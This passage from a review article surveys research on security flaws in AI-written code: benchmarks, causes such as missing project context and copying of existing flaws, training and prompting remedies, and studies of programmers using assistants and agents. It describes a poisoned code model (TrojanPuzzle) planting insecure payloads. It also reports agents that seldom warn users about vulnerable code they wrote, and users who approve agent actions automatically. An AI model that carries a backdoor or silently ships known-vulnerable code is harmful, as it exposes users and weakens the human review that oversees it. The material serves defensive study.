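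Veracode also does not explain how it weights the four flaws. If they counted equally, a model that passed 12 percent of the log injection tasks could score at most 78 percent overall, so a best score of 73 percent would be close to the maximum. A different weighting could noticeably raise or lower the score for the same answers.

Veracode also tests for only four flaws. The Last Secure Code Benchmark covers 24 types of weakness, and the models did worst on two that Veracode doesn't test. Finally, Veracode sells scanners, so it benefits when people worry about insecure code. But its figures are among the mildest in this field, and it has reported an improvement. The figures are milder partly because the tasks are small and the pass rate measures only security. Veracode's 62 percent pass rate and the 25 percent rate of secure, working code found by Wu, Ge and colleagues can both be true of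 the same generation of models.

The flat result for log injection is the most informative part of the series. If newer models were better at avoiding the flaw, the result should have changed as the set of models changed.

### Whether better coding models write less secure code

CyberSecEval's claim that more capable models write less secure code has lasted. Wu and colleagues, in their review of 149 papers, describe a tension in which "functional correctness rises even as security degrades". The original evidence was weak because CyberSecEval had no functional tests. A static analysis tool finds little to flag in a poor model's unfinished code, so the better models could have looked less secure only because they wrote more complete programs.

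Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the four models at programming, was the most secure on those tasks. Its answers passed the security tests 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.3 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest. Early in 2026, Endor Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor produced working code on 84.4 percent of tasks, the highest rate the company had measured, but secure code on only 7.8 percent.

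Across the 21 pairs of model and agent program on Endor Labs' June leaderboard, those with a higher working rate also tended to have a higher secure-and-working rate. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Part of that correlation is automatic, because only a working answer can count as secure. The share of working answers that were secure is a fairer measure, and its correlation with the working rate was close to zero, at −0.09. After rescoring, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in Cursor had the same working rate, 84.9 percent, but their secure-and-working rates were 11.2 and 24.0 percent. Many of the pairs share a model or an agent program, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent results would, but they do not support the idea that skill at programming makes code less secure.

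In the September results, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were better at programming than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and a larger share of their working answers was secure, about 42 percent compared with about 30. Haynes took the nearly equal shares for the two companies' models as a sign that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, but two models are too few to establish that.

The evidence suggests that skill at programming does not by itself make code secure. Patir and colleagues compared 42 configurations and found that larger models and models specialised for code did not reliably do better at writing code that was both working and secure. Kabanov's July 2026 study, which the security company Checkmarx funded, found a similar gap between function and security. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that four leading models wrote working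 code for 83 to 95 percent of tasks, but code that was also secure for 24 to 36 percent.

The improvement has so far made little difference to someone who accepts any program that works. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working but insecure code on 45 percent of the SusVibes tasks, and Fable 5.1 did so on 50 percent. Fable 5.1 avoids more vulnerabilities, but it also completes many tasks that Claude 4 Sonnet would have failed, and some of the resulting programs are insecure.

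## Experiments on why models write insecure code and what reduces it

Benchmarks measure how often a model's working code is insecure, but not why. To find causes, researchers keep the task and tests the same and change one thing, such as the training data or the code the model can see. They use the same method to measure how much a remedy improves security and how much it reduces the share of code that works.

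### Insecure examples and rewards for working code

The simplest explanation is that models imitate insecure public code. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tested this by running a static analysis tool over an existing collection of Python functions and keeping only those in which the tool found no vulnerability. A model trained on the remaining functions wrote code with fewer security issues and about the same functional correctness. Cotroneo and colleagues had already shown that adding a few insecure examples to fine-tuning data made their models write insecure code. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that insecure examples are one cause, but Xia and Alalfi don't present filtering as a complete solution.

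Reinforcement learning could then let the habit persist. In a common form of it, called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the others:

```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes the user lookup eight times and all eight versions work, but six build the query by joining strings and only two use a parameterised query. If the reward counts only functional tests, every attempt earns 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 0.5 to a solution that only worked and 1 to a solution that also passed the security tests. The mean is then 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.22,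 so each string-joining version has an advantage of −0.58 and each parameterised version has an advantage of +1.73.

Rewarding a model only for passing functional tests doesn't discourage its existing insecure habits, but that doesn't mean the reward creates them. Measuring the harm from this reward would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with this reward and one with a reward that also covers security. The main gains in *SecureVibe* are over the original model, so they show that security training helps, but not how much of the problem comes from rewarding functional tests alone.

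### What the model can see of the project

Sometimes the request and the file being edited don't contain enough information to write secure code. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The task was to write the part of its GIF reader that reads an image's dimensions. A width of zero makes the program divide by zero. The request did not mention this, but the library's readers for other formats all reject such images. When GPT-5.4's context included none of those checks, its code passed every functional test but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. When the context included the check from another reader, the model reproduced it every time.

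To study this, the researchers built CASE-BENCH, a benchmark of 145 tasks from 144 real CVEs in 51 projects. For each task, they deleted the vulnerable code, asked a model to write it again, and attacked the result with a working exploit. They kept the request the same and changed only which other code from the project the model saw. The table gives averages over six models, as percentages of all answers.

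| What the model saw | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the file to be edited | 56.9 | 12.6 |
| The file and a general security reminder | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| The file and as much of the project as fitted, about 118,000 tokens | 60.9 | 12.1 |
| The file and the code selected by the method best for function | 65.1 | 14.9 |
| The file and code that Claude Code selected | 63.8 | 16.3 |
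| The file, the path from untrusted input to a sensitive operation, and the checks along it | 61.2 | 18.1 |
| The file and the security-relevant code that experts had marked | 62.3 | 24.8 |

Context chosen by the experts almost doubled the share of answers that were both secure and working, so missing context is one cause of insecure code. It is far from the only one, because 37.5 percent of the answers written with that context worked but were still exploitable. The experts knew the vulnerability when they chose the code, so no tool could reliably match their selection. Of the automatic methods, only the one that followed untrusted input through the project did significantly better than providing the file alone.

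Models wrote secure, working code more often when they saw a *safeguard*, meaning code that defines or enforces a security rule. When the researchers removed one type of safeguard from the experts' selection, the secure-and-working rate fell by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Replacing it with irrelevant code of the same length lowered the rate by nearly as much, so seeing more code did not help by itself. Of the answers that were no longer both secure and working, about four in ten had stopped working at all.

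Context mattered most for rules that exist only in one project. On access control tasks, the models' code was both secure and working 2.0 percent of the time when they saw only the file to be edited, and 17.6 percent of the time when they saw the context experts had selected. One of these tasks came from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could once amend a patient's record. The code should have required a permission that appeared in only one other file. None of 18 answers was secure with only the file to be edited, compared with 12 of 18 with the experts' selection. When the models received general security advice instead of the project's own rule, some answers checked only that the user had logged in, and others required administrator rights, which locked out the doctors.

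Coding agents can search the project for such rules themselves, but in 1,305 runs, they named something functional, such as a file format, in 71 percent of their searches and a security concept in only 9 percent. The agents read at least 16 times as much code as the retrieval methods supplied, yet came across the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 percent of runs. They produced secure, working code in 34.5 percent of the runs where they found and used the safeguard, compared with 12.7 percent of the runs where they never saw it. This comparison may overstate the safeguard's effect, because tasks where it is easy to find may also be easier in other ways. In 41 percent of the runs where agents saw the safeguard, they didn't use it.

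An earlier benchmark, *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the same difference between function and security. It tested five models on 105 tasks from 30 Java projects. Retrieving related code from the project raised the number of working answers but made little difference to security. Without retrieval, no model produced secure, working code at the first attempt on more than 6 percent of the tasks. With retrieval, the best result was 7.6 percent. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the tasks concern log injection, on which even current models do badly.

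RealSec-bench and CASE-BENCH gave seemingly conflicting results on retrieving the functions along a vulnerable data path. In RealSec-bench, this often did worse than ordinary text search because it left out utility functions that the model needed to write code that compiled. A similar method was the best automatic one in CASE-BENCH, likely because it also retrieved the checks along the path. Without those checks, its gain shrank from 6.0 points to 1.2.

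### Copying flaws that are already there

The surrounding project can also make a model's code less secure. Yu, Fan and colleagues tested this in CASE-BENCH by adding one existing piece of code with the same weakness to the experts' selection. This raised the share of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still there. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

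Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, studied this copying in agents. In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications in a folder that already held up to five others. The new applications did not depend on the existing ones, and nobody told the agents to read them. The rate of secure, working applications was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications were insecure than when the folder was empty, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

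The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. The researchers chose 20 places where a memory error had once occurred and deleted the code there. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check. Each agent completed every task five times in each version. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code contained the check, and in 42 when it did not. Across five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points.

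Only the neighbouring code changed, so this is strong evidence that it caused the effect. However, the researchers tested only places with similar code elsewhere in the project, so the size of the effect may not apply to other tasks. An automatic search had found such code for 253 of 804 candidates. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the project compiled and the known exploit failed, and they did not run functional tests.

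Agents copied only the weaknesses that were relevant to the new application. When the neighbouring applications had weaknesses that could not occur in the new one, the new application's security changed little and in no consistent direction. Seeing insecure code is therefore unlikely to make a model generally careless, at least within one task.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. An instruction to follow the project's existing style, which many programmers give routinely, widened the gap between the secure and insecure C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in existing bugs, or a general request for good security practice, still left a gap of between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style. The warning apparently made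 them rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good examples from bad.

Three of the agents then reviewed their own vulnerable C and C++ code. When asked whether it contained any bugs, they identified the specific error in 69.9 percent of cases. The researchers did not ask about sound code, so it is unclear how often the agents would have reported errors there too. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5 percent of cases the agents cited similar, equally vulnerable code. Models may be wrong about their own reasons, but this explanation agrees with the experiment. Agents rarely mentioned the problem unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8 percent of the vulnerable cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

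### Failing to apply a known defence

If a model can find an error in its own code when asked, it had the knowledge to avoid it. Ilya Kabanov reached the same conclusion in *Capability Without Security* (July 2026). According to Lagonsin, Kabanov gave 200 tasks from CyberSecEval and SusVibes to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models wrote working code for 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, up from 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. In several cases Kabanov examined, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it.

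Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, initiated and funded the study. *The Weather Report*, Checkmarx's page for the original report, states that Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the models, the design and the conclusions. It also describes the main result differently, saying that 24 to 36 percent of working code was secure. On that reading, between 20 and 34 percent of all answers would have both worked and been secure, which would not change the conclusion much.

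Kabanov then tried four ways of closing the gap:

- A sentence telling the model to follow good security practice raised the secure-and-working rate by 1 to 8 points on the tasks set in real projects.
- More reasoning did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.
- Having the model write a *threat model* first, a description of who might attack the program and how, raised the rate to between 43 and 49 percent.
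- A separate security review afterwards, in addition to the threat model, raised it to between 47 and 56 percent.

The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, and about half the tasks still ended without a secure, working solution. Most of the improvement came from the threat model, probably because it focuses the language model on the particular program, whereas more reasoning may simply go toward making the program work.

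*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method, BRACE, has a model analyse the risks of the particular task before any code is written. On average across six models, BRACE produced secure, working code for a larger share of tasks than the other methods tested, and its code worked about as often as that of the unguided models. However, the test counted a task as solved if at least one of ten answers succeeded, which is more lenient than Kabanov's measure.

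*SecureVibe* gives some evidence about what agents do differently when they write secure code. Wang, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model, on SusVibes tasks that both had completed. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the relevant risk and test for it. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security tests had a correlation of 0.29 with planning for the risk, 0.20 with testing for it and 0.47 with writing a defence against it. The correlation with writing a defence is almost bound to be the highest, since a program with the right defence will usually pass. The correlations with planning and testing are weak, so planning helps but leaves much of the variation in test results unexplained.

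Results for a simple reminder vary widely. It added 1.3 points in CASE-BENCH, but when Sun and colleagues added a similar sentence to their web application tasks, with no neighbouring applications present, the rates of all three agents rose substantially. The models, agent programs and tasks all differed, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. One possible reason is that a reminder helps a model recall standard defences, such as parameterised queries, but gives it no information about which permission OpenEMR requires.

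Reminders can also make code less likely to work. In CASE-BENCH, the share of working programs fell by 1.8 points because some of the code rejected legitimate input. Zhao reports that on SusVibes, the hints about types of weakness slightly improved security but reduced the share of working solutions by up to 7 points. In RealSec-bench, general security guidelines cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working answers from 17 to 10 of the 105 tasks, although they helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

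### Training models to write secure code

A developer who can retrain the model does not have to rely on instructions. Much of this work began with two methods from ETH Zurich. SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) uses *prefix tuning*, which learns a short series of numbers that the model processes before the request and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. SafeCoder (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the weights on examples of secure and insecure code, so that the model learns to favour secure code. More recent methods are narrower. GoodVibe (2026), for example, changes only the parts of the network that seem most relevant to security.

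*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting strategies. Of the methods tested, fine-tuning most often removed the original weaknesses completely and least often introduced new ones. One of the prompting strategies introduced the most new weaknesses.

But the choice of training examples matters. Wang, Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B only on records of agents producing secure, working solutions. The model completed more tasks, but its solutions did not become reliably more secure. The researchers concluded that it had learned to imitate how the agents built features without learning to look for risks.

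They then used a more varied set of 1,648 examples. Some were ordinary programming tasks, and others came with information about the weakness to avoid. In about 200 of them, the model had to list the security requirements that a request left unstated, or write tests that could tell a vulnerable version from a secure one. This set produced better security than one of almost the same size that lacked those two kinds of exercise.

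After fine-tuning, the team compared two ways of continuing training. One was reinforcement learning with the rewards of 0.5 and 1 described above, and penalties for changes that were missing, could not be applied or failed all the tests. If all eight attempts at a task work but are insecure, they earn the same reward and the model again learns nothing, so this method can reinforce secure code only if the model sometimes writes it by itself.

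The other method gets around this by giving the model a hint. One copy of the model, the student, works on the task as usual. Another copy, the teacher, sees the same task together with a description of the vulnerability. Training then reduces this quantity:

```
sum over all tokens of  D( teacher's probabilities , student's probabilities )
```

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At every token of the student's own attempt, training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written with the hint, so the student gets guidance even on tasks it never solves securely. But the hint-guided model wrote working code less often on both benchmarks used to develop the method, because the hints sometimes distracted it from the task.

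Overall, the training raised the share of BaxBench solutions that were both secure and working by 6.9 percentage points. The same measure rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness that were absent from training, which suggests that the model learned more than how to avoid specific mistakes it had seen. The training also improved ordinary programming, by up to 4.1 points on a standard set of 500 software problems. The comparison model was fairly small and rarely considered security, so a leading model might gain less.

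Security tests take a lot of work to write, so some researchers instead use another model to score the code. Wang, Peng and colleagues cite SecCoderX (2026), which trains a model to recognise vulnerabilities and uses its output as the reward. Such a reward can cover far more tasks than tests can, but it also trains the code model to write whatever the scoring model accepts, which may not be secure.

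### Constraining the output and dividing the work

*Constrained decoding* changes how the program around the model chooses tokens, without retraining the model. A constraint rules out some possible next tokens, even if the model assigns them high probability. In the user lookup, the program could forbid the quotation mark and plus sign that join the name to the query, which would make the model more likely to use a placeholder. CoSec, a related method that Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses a second model trained for security to influence the choice of each token. A 2026 variant lets the model revise earlier code while it is still writing.

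These methods need access to the model's probabilities, which users of closed models often lack. They also work better against some weaknesses than others. A rule about tokens can exclude a dangerous function, but it can hardly specify which users may change a patient's record. A strict rule may leave the model unable to finish a correct program.

Users of any model can instead divide the work into stages. In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one model in four roles. A planner lists the steps needed to make the program work, and a coder writes a draft. A security advisor examines the plan and the draft, looks up the relevant guidance in published security standards, and turns it into instructions for this program. The coder then writes the final version. A reviewer checks it separately for function and for security, and can return it at most twice.

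Each role receives only the finished output of earlier stages, such as the plan, not the discussion behind it. The researchers had noticed that when reviewers could read each other's comments, the one checking whether the code worked started commenting on security and missed ordinary errors. When all the roles shared everything, GPT-4o mini wrote code that was both secure and working about 20 percentage points less often on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks.

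The table compares MACGen with asking the model directly. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and benchmark | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CWEval | 80.7 → 79.8 | 50.4 → 70.6 | 63 → 88 |
| GPT-4o, BaxBench | 45.7 → 49.7 | 21.2 → 31.1 | 46 → 63 |
| GPT-5.1, BaxBench | 45.2 → 62.5 | 35.7 → 51.5 | 79 → 82 |
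| Claude Sonnet 5, BaxBench | 58.2 → 79.3 | 42.4 → 61.2 | 73 → 77 |

MACGen raised the secure-and-working rate on CWEval by an average of 19.6 points across six models, while the working rate fell by only 0.6 points. For the two newer models on BaxBench, the gain came mostly from making many more programs work, and the secure share of working programs rose by only three or four points. Someone who already ran functional tests and discarded failures would see much less improvement in security than the main figures indicate.

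MACGen used about 221,000 tokens for 25 Python tasks with GPT-4o, which cost 91 cents. INDICT, an older method in which two critics discuss the code, cost $4.68 and scored lower. RESCUE, a simpler method that retrieves security guidelines and writes the code once, cost 23 cents. It scored about 3 points below MACGen on CWEval with GPT-4o, but about 2 points above it on the first attempt in a repeat test with more random variation in the answers. RESCUE may therefore provide most of MACGen's benefit at a lower cost.

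The researchers also tested each role separately with GPT-4o on CWEval. The security advisor alone raised the secure-and-working rate from 50.4 to 66.4 percent but reduced the working rate by almost 7 points. The reviewer alone raised the secure-and-working rate to 62.2 percent without reducing the working rate.

### When revision adds weaknesses

Repeated revision can make code less secure, even if a single review helps. Wu, Li and colleagues report in their review of AI for code that repeatedly asking a model to refine its code can increase the number of critical vulnerabilities. Each revision is new code written by the same model with the same tendencies, and a request to make the program faster or add a feature doesn't prompt it to address security any more than the original request did.

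Revision aimed at security has had better results. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 tasks, and had a model report weaknesses in them. The original model then repaired its program using the report and examples of similar real vulnerabilities. Two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Bandit, found 9 to 54 percent fewer weaknesses after the repairs. When the model also received the tools' findings, the reduction was 29 to 69 percent. Surikov cites earlier experiments by Bruni and colleagues in which repeatedly criticizing and improving the code removed up to 68.7 percent of vulnerabilities.

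Between 15 and 22 percent of the repairs introduced at least one new type of weakness. Usually they introduced only one, and the total number of weaknesses still fell. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest weaknesses left after repair with the tools' findings.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Surikov used the same two tools to guide some of the repairs and to judge all of them. In CASE-BENCH, static analysis missed 40 percent of the working programs that an exploit broke, so a program can pass the tools' checks and still be vulnerable. Surikov also did not measure whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair that removed a feature along with its weakness would count as a success. To catch both problems, a developer would have to rerun the functional and security tests after every revision.

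## Studies of programmers working with AI assistants

An insecure suggestion does harm only if the programmer keeps it. The programmer might reject it, repair it or not notice the flaw. Benchmarks don't test how programmers respond, so researchers have also given programmers the same tasks with and without an AI assistant and compared the security of their code.

Programmers may accept insecure code from an AI assistant because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Checking code for weaknesses takes considerable extra effort, since the code already appears to work.

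### Two early experiments with different answers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours to work on short programming problems in Python, JavaScript and C. Two thirds were undergraduates and 15 percent were professionals. Thirty-three had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, which answered requests in a separate window, and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web. Two raters judged each answer by hand.

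The table shows the percentage of answers that were secure, and the percentage that were both secure and correct, for the five problems the researchers scored. The first figure in each pair is for people with the assistant.

| Task | Secure | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21 / 43 | 21 / 43 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3 / 21 | 3 / 21 |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12 / 29 | 6 / 21 |
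| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36 / 50 | 24 / 43 |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21 / 14 | 0 / 7 |

People with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks. For the database task, the assistant often built queries by joining strings. For the folder task, it usually checked that a path began with the permitted folder's name, but not where the path led. People without the assistant sometimes learned the proper check from the web. One participant with the assistant received a signing function that lacked an import statement, added the import, tested that the function worked, and submitted it with the weakness still in it.

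These differences are less certain than the study's reputation suggests. Perry and colleagues report that 36 percent of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7 percent of the control group, which is one person. But their detailed results list 21 percent of the control group's answers as insecure, which is three people. If three is correct, the gap could easily be due to chance.

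The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for programming experience, student status and security classes. After correction for multiple comparisons, the assistant's effect was not statistically significant on any single task. Over all five tasks, the estimated odds of a secure answer with the assistant were roughly half the control group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.02 times the control group's odds. Because the interval just includes 1, the result is fairly good evidence of harm but not proof.

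The assisted group also rated its answers as more secure on every task, despite usually doing worse. On the folder task, assisted participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant's security at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. This looks like automation bias, although someone who had noticed the assistant make a mistake would naturally trust it less afterwards.

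*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an assistant that used a smaller Codex model and suggested short continuations as they typed. Three of the researchers read all the code together and recorded every weakness, counting those in MITRE's top 25 as severe.

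Whereas Perry and colleagues looked for a difference between the groups, Sandoval and colleagues tested whether any harm was below a limit. Medical researchers use such a *non-inferiority test* to show that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. The researchers chose a limit of 10 percent, so the hypothesis they tried to reject was

```
severe weaknesses per line, assisted  >  1.10 × severe weaknesses per line, control
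```

They could reject it for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Working functions matter more because people are more likely to use them. The assisted group's average for these functions was 22 percent lower, but the results varied too much between students to be conclusive.

The measure also favoured the assistant. Assisted students wrote more code, about 281 lines each compared with 248, and extra lines lower the number of weaknesses per line. The number of severe weaknesses per compiling function was slightly higher in the assisted group, at 2.21 compared with 2.09. The results are consistent with a small effect in either direction, so they don't support the paper's stronger statement that language models introduce no new security risks.

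Sandoval and colleagues also traced the origin of the 564 weaknesses in the assisted group's code. The students had written about 60 percent of the code themselves, and that portion contained 63 percent of the weaknesses. The assistant's suggestions were therefore about as insecure as the students' own code. One common mistake left the program using memory that it might already have released. In 17 of the 24 files with this mistake, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions containing it and accepted five.

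Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, calls the two studies' conclusions "partly conflicting", but the experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

- Three of the tasks on which Perry and colleagues saw harm depended on choosing a safe library, setting or form of query, and one wrong choice made the answer insecure. The shopping list required many small checks on memory, which both groups often left out.
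- The assistant in the first experiment could write a whole function on request. The other offered at most 64 tokens at a time, so students had to write more of the program themselves.
- Two hours leave less time for checking than two weeks.

In the study by Perry and colleagues, the C task was the only one without a clear disadvantage for the assisted group. However, the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly for that task. The result therefore provides little evidence about how people handle an assistant's C code, or about whether the programming language matters.

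### Developers with a poisoned assistant

In both experiments, the assistant's mistakes were accidental. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested whether developers would notice insecure code that an attacker had taught a model to write.

The researchers began with an online survey of 238 people, 214 of them students. Ninety-five percent had used an AI coding tool. About 51 percent trusted code completion often or always, compared with 12 percent for tools that generate code from a description. Most of those who distrusted the tools complained of wrong or unsuitable code, and only three people mentioned security. In an email follow-up, 92 percent of those who replied had not known about poisoning attacks.

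The laboratory study involved 30 professional developers from three companies, who had an average of ten years of programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten developers had a completion tool, ten had a generation tool and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters, which the researchers had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. They did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security.

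The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's IP address by running a system command. The poisoned model suggested a fixed encryption key, ECB encryption, an SQL query built by joining strings, and a way of running the command that allows command injection. The table shows the percentage of developers whose finished code had each weakness, with the percentage who took it from the poisoned suggestion in brackets.

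| Weakness | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100 (90) | 80 (40) | 44 |
| ECB encryption | 80 (80) | 30 (30) | 11 |
| SQL injection | 90 (90) | 80 (30) | 90 |
| Command injection | 70 (70) | 50 (30) | 20 |

With ten people and four weaknesses, there were 40 cases for each tool in which a payload could end up in someone's program. It did in 33 cases with the generation tool and 13 with the completion tool. Professional developers can evidently pass on a poisoned model's payload without noticing, and usually did when the tool wrote the whole function.

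The completion tool did less damage mainly because developers relied on it less. Most began by searching the web, then pasted or retyped what they found. Pasted code did not activate the tool, and developers retyping an example often ignored its suggestions. One developer had already chosen a secure encryption mode but, while fixing an unrelated error, accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, which is insecure.

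The comparison with no tool does not isolate the effect of poisoning, because no group had a clean assistant. Some of the difference may come from using any assistant in place of documentation. The poisoned generation tool gave nine developers injectable SQL queries, but most of them might well have written such queries anyway, since nine of the ten developers without a tool did. The tenth reported avoiding the weakness by accident while removing errors. The attack probably did make a difference for ECB encryption, which only one developer without a tool used.

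Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005). But their test treats 118 results from only 30 people as independent, and someone who accepts one insecure suggestion may be more likely to accept the next. The p-value therefore overstates the strength of the evidence, though the gap between the two tools is large.

Security expertise helped little. None of the eight security specialists with an AI tool created a safe encryption key. Most knew about security issues in general but not about safe encryption practice, and they said they had focused on making the program work in the time available.

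### Newer assistants

All three experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones. Two studies published in 2026 used newer assistants and found no significant overall effect on security.

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelance site Upwork. They asked each developer to build the accounts and link list for a small website in Python and to pay attention to security. The developers worked with Google's free Gemini assistant, with the paid version or without AI. The researchers gave each working program a point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

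The difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close to statistical significance (p = 0.065), so a modest benefit remains possible, though it would have varied by type of vulnerability. About 40 percent of programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19 percent with Gemini. For SQL injection, the figures were 21 and about 10 percent. But around 95 percent of programs in every group allowed *cross-site request forgery*, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Gemini may have helped with well-known defences but left out one that the developers did not think to request.

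More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but security experience again made no significant difference. Several developers said they used their own knowledge to check Gemini's output. The researchers could not see how participants had prompted it and relied on them to report which tools they had used. They excluded 30 people who admitted to breaking the rules of their group.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers each do two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and the other without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection in Java, and the other was to let a program read a Gmail account with the owner's permission. Half the developers used Copilot for the connection task and half for the Gmail task, and the researchers varied the order.

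Copilot helped developers write working code but did not significantly improve its security. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later prompted Copilot about specific security problems, it corrected some of them.

In all five experiments, the researchers judged code submitted by individual programmers. Companies often put code through peer review and static analysis before release, and either might catch a query built by joining strings. But a reviewer may share the programmer's trust in the assistant, and these experiments do not show how many weaknesses a reviewer would find.

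### Supervising coding agents

Someone using a coding agent may read less of the code than the participants in those experiments did, and must also decide which commands to let the agent run. A harmful command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who reported carefully reviewing most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none. The survey cannot show why, but one possibility is that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

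People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people decide on agents' requests for permission, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which developers' behaviour differed from what they had said they would do. They looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

Frequent requests for approval can make user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For instance,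 a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These figures come from reported cases, so they do not show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be paying attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, developers reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. An agent that writes a working query that is vulnerable to injection does none of these things, so developers who supervise this way could easily miss the flaw.

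## Vulnerabilities in AI-written code in public repositories

Public repositories contain code that real projects accepted after whatever review they carried out. Researchers can search this code for weaknesses, follow it over time and link it to published vulnerabilities. But they must first identify which code a model wrote, and no fully reliable method exists.

### Identifying AI-written code

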